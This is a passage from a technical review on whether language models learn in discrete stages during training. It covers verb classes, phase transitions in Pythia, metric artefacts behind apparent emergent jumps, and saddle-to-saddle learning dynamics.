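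They took sentences that contain a verb followed by a preposition and "the", such as "Toby accordingly goes to the", and recorded the model's predictions for the next word. Verbs of giving should lead it to predict recipients, and verbs of motion should lead it to predict places. For each verb, they averaged the predictions over many sentences. They then compared verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

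$$D_{JS}(A,B) = \tfrac12 D(A\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(B\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(A+B),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when the model predicts the same for both verbs. If the model learns classes first, verbs from different classes should diverge before verbs within a class do.

For 35 verbs of giving and 36 of motion, the difference between classes appeared 50 training steps before any differences between verbs in the same class. For two smaller sets, reciprocal verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Differences within classes kept growing until the end of training, whereas the difference between giving and motion verbs peaked at step 3,000.

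A lead of 50 steps is short, and the two measures aren't equally sensitive. Jian and Manning detect differences between classes with a rank test, which can pick up a tiny difference if it is consistent, but they detect differences within a class by a visible rise in average divergence. The safer conclusion is that the model never learned individual verbs before their class.

The researchers also built a comparison learner that only counts which words occur with each verb. In this learner, verbs of the same class first became less similar, and became more similar again only as the counts accumulated. GPT-2 therefore isn't simply storing separate counts for each verb.

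A network that shares parameters between verbs could learn the class first without any separate class stage. Suppose a model's prediction for verb $v$ is a number $c+i_v$, where all $n$ verbs in the class share $c$ and only verb $v$ uses $i_v$. Let $r_v$ be the remaining error for that verb and $\bar r$ the average error over the class. With squared error, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = -(n+1)\,\bar r,\qquad \frac{d(r_v-\bar r)}{dt} = -(r_v-\bar r).$$

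With 35 verbs, the model learns what the verbs have in common 36 times as fast as it learns how each one differs, because every verb contributes to the gradient for $c$ but only one contributes to the gradient for each $i_v$. Both kinds of learning start at once, so in this sketch the model learns the class first because it is faster to learn, not because learning the differences depends on it.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

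An artificial language lets researchers check this order using categories they know in advance. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) generated strings from four categories of 40 tokens each, always in the order M, N, P, Q. They split N, P and Q into halves, and split the halves of P and Q into quarters. The subcategories had to match, so a token from one quarter of P could precede only tokens from the corresponding quarter of Q. An unrelated token at the beginning or end of each string kept the model from relying on fixed positions.

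In one small transformer, the embeddings had separated into the broad categories by step 24,000, into the halves by step 69,000 and into the quarters by step 134,000. Wang and colleagues then trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the correct category. On average, the models learned the broad categories first and the quarters last. Changing the order of M, N and P did not alter this.

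Early on, the models made systematic mistakes. In one model at step 15,000, the 40 most probable tokens for the last position were the 40 tokens of Q, but tokens from Q's four quarters were mixed together. The model gave some combinations it had never seen higher probabilities than others it had seen.

The loss gives a simple reason to expect this order. The language has 170 tokens, not counting the end-of-string marker, so a uniform guess gives a loss of $\ln 170 \approx 5.1$ nats. Knowing that the last token comes from Q reduces this to $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$, knowing which half of Q it comes from to $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, and knowing which quarter to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The first step lowers the loss by about 1.4 nats and the other two by about 0.7 each. The broad pattern also appears in every string, while any given narrow pattern appears in only one in four.

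The models had only one layer, one attention head and four numbers to represent each token, which may have made the narrow categories unusually hard to learn. Wang and colleagues describe the progression as a gradient. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, often enough to establish the order, but averaging over 100 models could hide sudden changes in single runs.

### Do the orders conflict?

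Models learn short n-grams before longer ones, so their predictions depend first on nearby words and later on more distant ones. In the artificial language, models learn "global" patterns before "local" ones, but there the terms describe how broad a category is, not how far apart words are. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn to use more distant words independently of learning finer distinctions among words at the same distance.

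The results of Jian and Manning show both orders in the same model. Within each construction, the class comes before or together with the single verb. Across constructions, the contrasts that depend on nearer words mostly come first. They also tested whether the model distinguishes "hadn't astounded", which needs an object, from "hadn't fallen", which doesn't. A third test compared relative clauses with similar sentences, as in "the person that they sold the land to" and "the person thinks that they sold the land to", where only the second still needs a noun at the end. The distances below come from counting words in their examples:

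| Contrast | Words between the deciding word and the prediction | Start of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs with and without an object | 0 | Before step 100 |
| Verb classes | 2 or more | After step 100 |
| Relative clauses, reciprocal verbs | 4 | About step 950 |
| Relative clauses, verbs of giving | 6 | About step 1,900 |

A bigram predictor could make the first contrast, because it needs only the current token. The apparent first stage of grammar may therefore be part of n-gram learning. Distance can't fully explain the order of learning, because the model separated the verb classes before it handled relative clauses, even though some of the sentences with verbs of giving have five words in between.

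Frequency could produce both orders. A short sequence occurs at least as often as any longer sequence that contains it, and a class occurs at least as often as any of its members. Jian and Manning acknowledge that the frequency of each construction might explain the order in which learning starts.

Researchers disagree over whether these are separate stages. Jian and Manning describe abrupt, sequential learning and contrast it with earlier work by Evanson and colleagues, who found a similar order but with abilities improving gradually and in parallel. Jian and Manning's own dates show some overlap, since the difference between verbs of giving and motion was still growing at step 3,000, well after the model had begun to learn relative clauses. The dates mark where learning starts, with no plateaus between them, and all fall within the first 0.5% of the training run.

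The choice of measure can also change the order. Many researchers estimate when a model learns a concept by training a probe at each checkpoint. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* points out that this method assumes changes in the probe's accuracy reflect what the model itself is learning. A probe might find information in the internal state long before the model uses it to predict words, so an order based on probes may not match one based on predictions.

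### Early changes in billion-parameter models

Studies of larger models have mostly measured general properties of their internal states and weights instead of particular abilities. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints of a single run. They fed it 96 long documents and calculated two numbers for each document at each layer:

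$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}},\qquad d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the average token vector in this document and the average in the others, and $C$ is the covariance of the token vectors within the document. When $u$ is large, one can tell from a token's vector which document the token came from. The second number, $d_C$, is the effective number of directions in which the vectors vary. If they vary equally in $k$ directions, $d_C$ equals $k$.

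From one layer to the next, these two numbers trace a path. In eight fully trained models from five families, the paths all settled in the same small region, while in most of 156 untrained networks they drifted away from it. Song and colleagues therefore measured what fraction of Pythia's later-layer states lay in this region at each checkpoint. They also fitted the equation

$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + F(x_t) + \eta_t,$$

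where $x_t$ is the position at layer $t$, $v_t$ is the latest move, $F$ is a pull that depends only on position, and $\eta_t$ is noise. The inertia coefficient $\alpha$ measures how far each move continues the previous one.

Between steps 256 and 512, the fraction of states in the region jumped from almost zero to the vast majority. The inertia coefficient dropped at the same time, from a fitted level of about 0.54 to about −0.04. The rate at which neighbouring paths draw together rose from about zero to a positive value, but without a jump. Song and colleagues interpret these changes together as a phase transition.

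Pythia has no checkpoint between these two steps, so the change may have been gradual. The two quantities that jumped aren't independent evidence, because both come from the same paths. A path's position can also be misleading, since 89% of the later-layer states were already in the region at step 0, but only because the paths happened to be passing through it.

The interval lies between the points where Pythia most resembles a unigram predictor and a bigram predictor. It also fits Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads start to form, which gives about 390 steps for Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens. Song and colleagues did not test for induction heads, so they may have detected the effect of these heads on the internal states or something else that happens at the same time.

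The model's output changes in the same early period. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits for each prediction from highest to lowest and found that the logit at rank $r$ was close to $\mu - s\log r$. Random numbers drawn from a normal distribution fit this formula nearly as well, so the fit is not evidence of learning. The slope $s$, however, rose from about 0.2 before training to between 1.4 and 1.7 in trained models. The tenth most probable token is 63% as probable as the first at a slope of 0.2, but only 3% as probable at a slope of 1.5.

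In Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, the normalised curve had clearly taken shape by step 512. Narashiman and colleagues describe the change as progressive, but they compared only steps 8, 64, 512 and 143,000, so they could not tell a gradual change from a sudden one.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, divide training into a fast phase and a slow one. They trained two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million parameters, and two LLaMA models, with 0.5 and 2 billion. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The researchers divided them by their sum, which leaves only their proportions, and measured how much the proportions changed from step to step. (Xu's spectral edge, by contrast, comes from the singular values of recent updates.)

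In the smallest model, the proportions changed rapidly for about 1,000 steps while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. The changes then became roughly 100 times smaller, just as the loss began its long, slow decline, even though the weights were still far from their final values. Zhang and colleagues found that the slowdown in the proportions and the start of the slow decline in loss occurred close together in all four models and under different learning-rate schedules and optimisers.

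Their theory, worked out for a one-layer transformer, bounds the change per step by a quantity proportional to $\eta/\lVert W\rVert$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lVert W\rVert$ is the size of the weights. As the weights grow, an update of the same size changes their proportions less, so the proportions would settle regardless of what the model had learned. This is good evidence for a general change of pace in models of up to 2 billion parameters, but it doesn't identify a new computation, so it doesn't meet that criterion for a stage.

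*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) comes closer to examining what larger models learn. It tracks concepts in seven models, including several from the Pythia suite, and measures their effect on the models' predictions. In the Pythia models, these measures tended to increase over training at every layer examined. With only eight checkpoints per model, the study does not establish whether the changes between them were smooth.

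The claims therefore hold at very different scales and levels of detail:

| Work | Models | Checkpoints | What they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | BERT-Base, 12 layers | Change measured over 5,000 steps | A sharp rise in syntactic attention, then in grammar |
| Jian and Manning | GPT-2 small | 450 in 400,000 steps | An order in which learning starts |
| Wang and colleagues | One layer, one head | Every 1,000 steps | Broad categories before narrow ones |
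| Song and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | 19, with none between steps 256 and 512 | A large change within one doubling of training time |
| Narashiman and colleagues | Pythia, 410M and 1B | 4 | Most of the change complete by step 512 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 and LLaMA, 124M to 2B | Step-to-step change | A fast phase, then a slow one |

Missing early checkpoints are a serious problem for still larger models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model from step 1,000 onwards, and lists none for OLMo3 between step 0 and step 1,000. If these models change as early as Pythia-1.4B does, the transition would be over before step 1,000. Song and colleagues measured models with up to 14 billion parameters, but only after training had finished, so their results can't show whether those models reached their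 final state abruptly.

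## Are the jumps real or produced by the way training is measured?

The measurements described so far could all be accurate even if models improve gradually. A logarithmic time axis, sparse checkpoints, a strict metric or a rule that searches for plateaus can each make smooth learning look abrupt. Conversely, a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden changes, so the absence of visible jumps isn't evidence of gradual learning.

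### Axes, checkpoints and search rules

A logarithmic axis makes late changes look fast. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. *PolyPythias* describes an initial learning phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and a critical phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two phases look equally long on a logarithmic axis, but the second lasts ten times as many steps and takes up 63% of the run.

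Uneven checkpoint spacing can also make steady change look like stages. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, at each Pythia checkpoint and measured the angle between consecutive probes. The angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then shrank. But the gaps between checkpoints also grow until step 1,000 and then stay the same. If the probes had turned at a constant rate per step, the angle would have grown and levelled off in much the same way. The later decrease does require the probes to have turned more slowly, but that slowdown could have been gradual.

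Sparse checkpoints still put an upper limit on how long a change took. The change that Song and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512 can't have lasted much more than 256 steps, or less than 0.2% of the run. But it could have taken up half of the training up to step 512, so it may have been gradual when plotted on a logarithmic axis.

Searching for stages can also produce false positives, because a search for the sharpest bend, or for plateaus with a loose tolerance, will find something in almost any noisy curve.

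### All-or-nothing metrics

The best-known sceptical argument about metrics comes from a debate about model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring could produce these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$, which can stay near zero for a long time while $p$ improves steadily.

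The same thing can happen during training. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of a five-token answer falls smoothly, to about a third for every tenfold increase in training steps:

| Step | Loss per token | Probability per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.16 | 4% | 4.8 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 73% | 1.4 | 21% |
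| 100,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

A test with 100 questions can't measure an accuracy below 1%, so the ability would seem to be missing until after step 1,000. But the number of wrong tokens shows the model was improving all along.

Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic tasks with the GPT-3 models to test whether the jumps come from the way performance is measured. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

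"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created a jump on purpose through the choice of metric. The reconstruction error of a set of small image networks fell smoothly with network size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. The paper argues that some reported emergent abilities seem to come from the analysis, but it doesn't claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

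*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that the jumps remained on three text-generation tasks under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues later weakened this evidence by showing in simulations that BLEU and one version of ROUGE also change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. BLEU, for instance, can be zero if no sequence of four words matches the reference.

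*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that continuous metrics can mislead too. One metric it criticizes is the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. It measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose that each of four options is right equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, even though neither has learned anything about the questions. A smooth improvement of this kind could hide a real jump in ability.

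The same paper redefines an emergent ability as one that models with a lower pre-training loss have and models with a higher loss lack. It concludes, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities appear at a tipping point in the loss that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate". This makes the debate more relevant to training, since the loss falls during a run. But late in training the loss changes so slowly that a model could take many thousands of steps to pass a tipping point.

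*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also reports that some tasks still show discontinuities, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

The metric objection weakens some of the evidence for learning stages more than the rest. Chen and colleagues' attachment score depends only on which word gets the most attention, so a small shift can turn a wrong guess into a right one. BLiMP has a similar threshold for each pair of sentences. But the loss of Chen and colleagues' model, which has no threshold, fell steeply at about the same time. For the same reason, a scoring threshold can't explain the bump in the loss when induction heads form, or the delayed fall of the test loss in grokking.

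### How averaging hides jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how a smooth loss curve could arise from abrupt learning. They assume that prediction depends on a large number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. The $k$-th most common skill helps with a share of samples

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

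and takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$ to learn. After $S$ steps, a model has therefore learned about $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills, up to a constant. If every skill lowers the loss equally on the samples that need it, the remaining excess loss is proportional to

$$S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

This is a smooth power law, although the model acquires every skill in a single jump.

How smooth the curve looks depends on the number of skills. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.4$ and that the model learns the first skill at step 100, so that it learns the $k$-th at step $100\,k^{1.4}$. The percentages below are shares of the initial excess loss:

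| | 10 skills | 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Step of the last jump | 2,500 | 1.6 million |
| Drop from the 1st skill | 47% | 34% |
| Drop from the 10th skill | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Loss left after the 10th skill | 0 | 28% |
| Largest drop after the 10th skill | None | 1.2% |

With 10 skills, the loss curve is a staircase. With 1,000, the first few drops are still large, but the first ten skills take up less than 0.2% of a linear time axis. Over the rest of the run, 990 small drops together look like a smooth curve. On a logarithmic axis, the first ten skills take up a third of the plot, so the same run looks like a staircase that turns into a slope.

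Real transitions take time, which smooths the curve further. Suppose a drop starting at step $t$ lasts $t/10$ steps. With 10 skills, each drop ends before the next begins, but with 1,000 skills, each drop from the sixteenth onwards starts before the previous one ends, so the curve has no plateaus from there on.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small network on 500 artificial tasks, some of which came up much more often than others. In each task, the network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the total loss fell smoothly.

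The evidence from language is less clear. In a comparison of Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on several skills. However, they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process could be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one run per size. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* gives better evidence for stages, because it tracks tokens over training time and the drops came at similar times with different seeds.

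The quantization model is still in use. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, derives a scaling law for limited data from it. But a good fit to a power law can't show that skills are discrete, because other theories predict power laws without discrete skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with the number of training steps.

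### Splitting the loss by example and direction

If an average hides jumps, splitting it up should reveal them. Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by example and also by direction of movement in parameter space. At regular intervals during training, they found the direction in which the loss curved most, excluding directions already in their set. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, they estimated how much an update $\Delta\theta$ changed the loss through its movement along $b$:

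$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b,\nabla L(x)\rangle\langle b,\Delta\theta\rangle + \tfrac12\,\kappa_b(x)\,\langle b,\Delta\theta\rangle^2,$$

where $\kappa_b(x)$ is the curvature of the loss on $x$ along $b$. Adding up these changes gives a separate loss curve for every example and direction. They then grouped examples with similar curves, one direction at a time.

They first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but not the cases where the model must carry a 1 from the previous column. No group was more than 51% carries. Grouping the curves along single directions produced a group that was 97% carries. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found several grammatical groups, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

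The evidence that these groups improve suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues dated each curve by its sharpest bend, and counted a group as a hidden breakthrough if its average date came after step 1,000, when the addition model's overall loss had flattened. Of the groups from single directions, 35.5% met this test, and none of the groups from the ordinary loss did. But the test doesn't require the bend to be especially sharp, so a late, gradual improvement would also count.

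They also repeated the analysis with random directions, and only 3.1% of groups had hidden breakthroughs, so the formula alone doesn't explain the result. But the result does depend on choosing directions in which the loss curves strongly, and these may be the directions most likely to show sharp changes. Finding the carrying skill depended less on this choice, since random directions still produced a group with 90% carries.

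A sudden drop in loss along one direction also may not mean a sudden change in behaviour, because a rise along another direction can cancel it. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it. In the Wikipedia model, these were more than half of the tokens on average. The carrying result is the most convincing part of their work, because they could check it against a skill they had defined independently of the loss curves.

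### Fitting hidden states to a run

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for stages in the weights. They tracked 14 statistics, such as the average size and spread of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them, which assumes that the network is in one of a fixed number of hidden states at each checkpoint. Each state has its own typical values of the statistics, and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs how well a model fits against how many parameters it has.

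Hu and colleagues identified six states in the training of networks learning modular addition. The 40 runs took different routes through these states, and the time spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in how long the networks took to generalise. When the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activations, and used smaller batches, the networks learned about 30 times faster and all followed the same route through three states.

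The method also detected a difference between five BERT runs whose loss decreased at roughly the same rate. The average weight initially fell in two runs and rose in the other three.

The states therefore describe real differences between runs, but they can't show that training is discrete, because a hidden Markov model can only represent training as a sequence of discrete states. Hu and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. They describe the training of one image classifier as smooth, but the method still divided it into five states. It found six states for a second classifier, the same number as for modular addition. The number of states also depends on the method. For modular addition, a hidden Markov model of a single statistic had 15 states, and a standard clustering algorithm found 16.

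Suppose, for example, that one statistic rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 1,000 checkpoints. Using two states instead of one lets each state cover half the range, which halves the spread around their typical values and raises the log-likelihood by almost 700. In the same units, the BIC penalty for the extra parameters is only about 17. Two states therefore score better than one on BIC, and adding more would improve the score further, even though the line has no stages.

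A better test would be to compare the hidden Markov model with a model whose hidden state can change continuously, and see which predicts unseen runs more accurately.

### What different seeds can show

Repeating a run with other seeds shows whether a jump was due to chance. Across the 50 PolyPythias runs, models of the same size usually had similar accuracy curves. The only two outliers were runs of the 410-million-parameter model, and both had spikes in their loss.

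Van der Wal and colleagues also measured agreement between the answers of same-sized models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two multiple-choice tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, around step 1,000, and then fell to about 0.5. One would expect this if the models all start by learning the same simple statistics.

However, all 50 runs used the same learning-rate schedule, checkpoint spacing and metrics. Any artefact of these would appear with every seed, so consistency between seeds rules out chance but not a shared flaw in the measurement.

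Averaging over seeds can hide jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models of different sizes to add numbers and tested them on inputs longer than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did poorly. Depending on the seed, performance could therefore jump or improve steadily as model size increased.

This experiment is again about model size, but averaging over training runs causes the same problem. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% accuracy at a different time, their average rises in ten steps of 10 percentage points, although no run has an accuracy between 0% and 100% at any time. Researchers therefore need to look at each run as well as the average.

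### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to deal with all these artefacts at once. Several checkpoints should fall within the transition, and researchers should report its length in steps so that readers can judge it on either time axis. The metric should be continuous but specific to the ability. One option is the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one. This has no threshold and, when averaged over balanced questions, doesn't improve just because a model spreads its guesses more evenly. Researchers should also train with several seeds and plot a separate curve for each.

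The test also needs a smooth null model, a set of artificial runs in which learning is gradual by design. Researchers could fit a smooth curve to each quantity they track, add noise like that in the real runs, and sample the result at the same checkpoints. In the artificial runs, common patterns should improve before rare ones, because gradual learning would produce that order too. Researchers could then use the same rule to find stages in both sets of runs. If the artificial runs have about as many stages as the real ones, and the changes are just as sharp, the stages aren't evidence of discrete learning.

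Real models can also serve as a control. Olsson and colleagues found no bump in the loss of their one-layer transformers, so the bump in the deeper models can't come from the measurement alone. They also saved checkpoints of their small models often enough. The formation of induction heads therefore comes closer to passing the whole test than any other transition seen in language models so far.

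## Why would training pause and then jump?

Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, so a jump that isn't an artefact of measurement needs an explanation. The most developed explanation is saddle-to-saddle learning. At a saddle, the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. A model that comes close to a saddle learns very slowly for a while, drifts away, improves quickly, and slows down again near the next one. Researchers have solved this process exactly for a simple linear network and partly for small transformers on artificial sequences, but for language models the explanation is still mostly an analogy.

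### Why a product of weights learns slowly at first

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. A single matrix can compute any function this network can, but the two-layer network learns differently.

They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into components. Each component pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together in the data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are suitably aligned, the components don't affect one another. What the network has learned of a component is then a product of two weights, $a = w_1w_2$, and gradient descent on the squared error gives

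$$\tau\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-a),\qquad \tau\frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. If the two weights are equal, it follows that

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2a(s-a)}{\tau}.$$

As in the toy model of the induction circuit, each weight learns slowly while the other is small. Learning also slows when $a$ is near $s$, because little error remains. Between the two, $a$ follows an S-shaped curve that reaches half strength at

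$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right),$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value.

| Strength $s$ | Half strength from $a_0 = 0.001$ | Half strength from $a_0 = 0.000001$ | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9τ | 3.6τ | 1.1τ |
| 1 | 3.5τ | 6.9τ | 2.2τ |
| 0.5 | 6.2τ | 13.1τ | 4.4τ |

The components' strengths determine the order in which they are learned, and the starting value determines how long each takes to appear. A smaller starting value delays each rise without changing its duration. With a starting value of 0.1, all three components reach half strength between 0.7τ and 1.4τ, and the loss falls in one smooth curve. With 0.001, the second component reaches 10% of its strength just before the first reaches 90%, so there is hardly a plateau between them. With 0.000001, the first has finished rising at 4.2τ and the second begins at 5.8τ, leaving a clear pause.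 The same smooth equations can therefore produce stages or no stages, depending on the starting value.

A smaller starting value also makes the rises look sharper on a logarithmic time axis. The middle component takes 2.2τ to rise in either case, but elapsed training time nearly doubles during the rise with a starting value of 0.001 and grows by only 38% with one of 0.000001.

A network with a single layer of weights has no such pauses. The strength $a$ of each component approaches its final value $s$ according to $da/dt = (s-a)/\tau$, so every component that starts from zero reaches half its final value after 0.69τ, whatever that value is. The pauses come from multiplying weights together, and the data alone would not produce them.

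During a plateau, the gradient is small because the components the network has learned have no error left to correct and the weights for the others are still close to zero. The network is therefore near a saddle. Saxe and colleagues note that this kind of network has no local minima worse than the best solution, so training can always continue.

In simulations, networks that started from small random weights, without the special alignment, closely followed the calculated curves. A network with a nonlinear activation function did too, though Saxe and colleagues expect this to depend on the task.

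### When neurons or attention heads take turns

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the idea to networks made of neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. It proves that a solution at which a smaller network would stop learning is also a stationary point of a larger one. The larger network can implement that solution by giving the extra head zero weights, or by making it a copy of an existing head and dividing the output between the two. A model with many heads can therefore pause at the best solution available to a model with one head, then at the best available with two.

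Whether training pauses depends on how quickly the model's parts grow relative to one another. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways one part can outgrow the others.

Whether a linear network learns components one at a time depends on their relative strengths in the data. If the weights start at size $\varepsilon$, then by the time those for the strongest component (strength $s_1$) have grown to ordinary size, those for the next (strength $s_2$) have reached only about $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a second component half as strong as the first, this is about 0.03, so the network learns the first component before it has learned much of the second. If the second component is 95% as strong, the result is about 0.7, and the network learns both together.

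In a simplified attention layer without the softmax, differences in the initial weights make heads develop at different times. A head's effect here depends on a product of more than two weights, so a small lead grows. As a rough sketch, suppose each head's weights grow at a rate equal to their square. If one head starts at 0.011 and another at 0.010, the first reaches 1 while the second is still at 0.10, so a 10% lead has become tenfold. Which head develops first is then a matter of chance, even if the data determine what it learns.

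When the data cause the separation, many neurons come to share the same few directions, but when the initialisation causes it, a few heads have large weights and the others stay near zero.

Mathematicians have proved that these stationary points exist, but the claim that training passes near one after another rests partly on heuristic arguments. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), the claim has been proved for linear networks and, with particular training data, for two-layer nonlinear networks. Proving it for the whole course of training in deeper networks remains an open problem.

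### Counting tokens within a sequence

Transformers do pause at simpler solutions when the data allow only a few. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The sequences used only two or three different tokens, and each came from a new chain with random probabilities. Because the probabilities change with every sequence, a model can't store them in its weights, as it can with the bigram statistics of a language. It has to estimate them by counting which tokens follow which within the sequence.

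The best prediction that token $j$ follows token $i$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far, $N_i$ is how often any token has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of different tokens. If A has been followed three times by A and once by B, the probability of another A after A is 4/6. A model can compute this with a statistical induction head, which attends to all the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one.

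A simpler strategy is to count how often each token has occurred and ignore the order. With a vocabulary of two tokens and long sequences, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Counting single tokens lowers the average loss to about 0.56, and counting pairs lowers it to about 0.48.

The two-layer, attention-only models used these strategies in that order. Their loss dropped quickly to the level of single-token counting, hardly changed for a long time, then dropped quickly again to near the best possible value. During the plateau, their predictions were much closer by KL divergence to single-token counting than to pair counting, and at the second drop this reversed. The loss of one-layer models never dropped a second time. In a task where each token depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform guessing, then single-token, pair and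 triple counting.

Edelman and colleagues also found that the simpler solution seems to delay the better one. They trained models on chains in which single-token counts carry no information, because all tokens are equally common in the long run. These models learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

However, the model may learn faster on the changed data partly because counting pairs lowers the loss more there. If there are two tokens and both repeat with the same random probability, single-token counts are useless and counting pairs lowers the loss by 0.19 nats. In the original task, counting pairs lowers the loss by only about 0.08 nats once the model has learned to count single tokens.

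A reduced model with two sets of weights shows how the detour can arise. One set determines how far back the first layer looks, and the other determines which tokens the second layer matches. At the first training step, the matching weights move towards the right solution, and the weight for matching a token to itself grows about four times as much as the others. The first layer's gradient, however, mostly favours the current position over earlier ones, and looking back by one token becomes dominant only at the second step. If the matching weights learn slowly, the reduced model is close to single-token counting in the meantime.

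The calculation also unexpectedly predicted that the first layer would temporarily learn to look back by three, five or other odd numbers of tokens as well as by one, although the longer distances are useless. The full transformers showed the same pattern shortly before their second drop. But the reduced model spent little time, if any, at the single-token solution, so it explains the order of the stages better than it explains the length of the pause.

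### Why the gradient nearly vanishes at simpler solutions

Varre and colleagues explain the pause through the loss landscape. They use a simplified two-layer transformer that can count n-grams within a sequence. Each first-layer head attends a fixed distance back, whatever tokens are there, and copies the token at that position into its own part of the vector. For trigrams, one head copies the previous token and another copies the one before that. The single second-layer head then attends to earlier places with the same history and predicts the average of the tokens that came next, so the model needs no final softmax. Switching off the head that attends two tokens back turns the trigram counter into a bigram counter.

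To see why training would slow down there, consider the gradient for a parameter $\theta$, which is the average over sequences of

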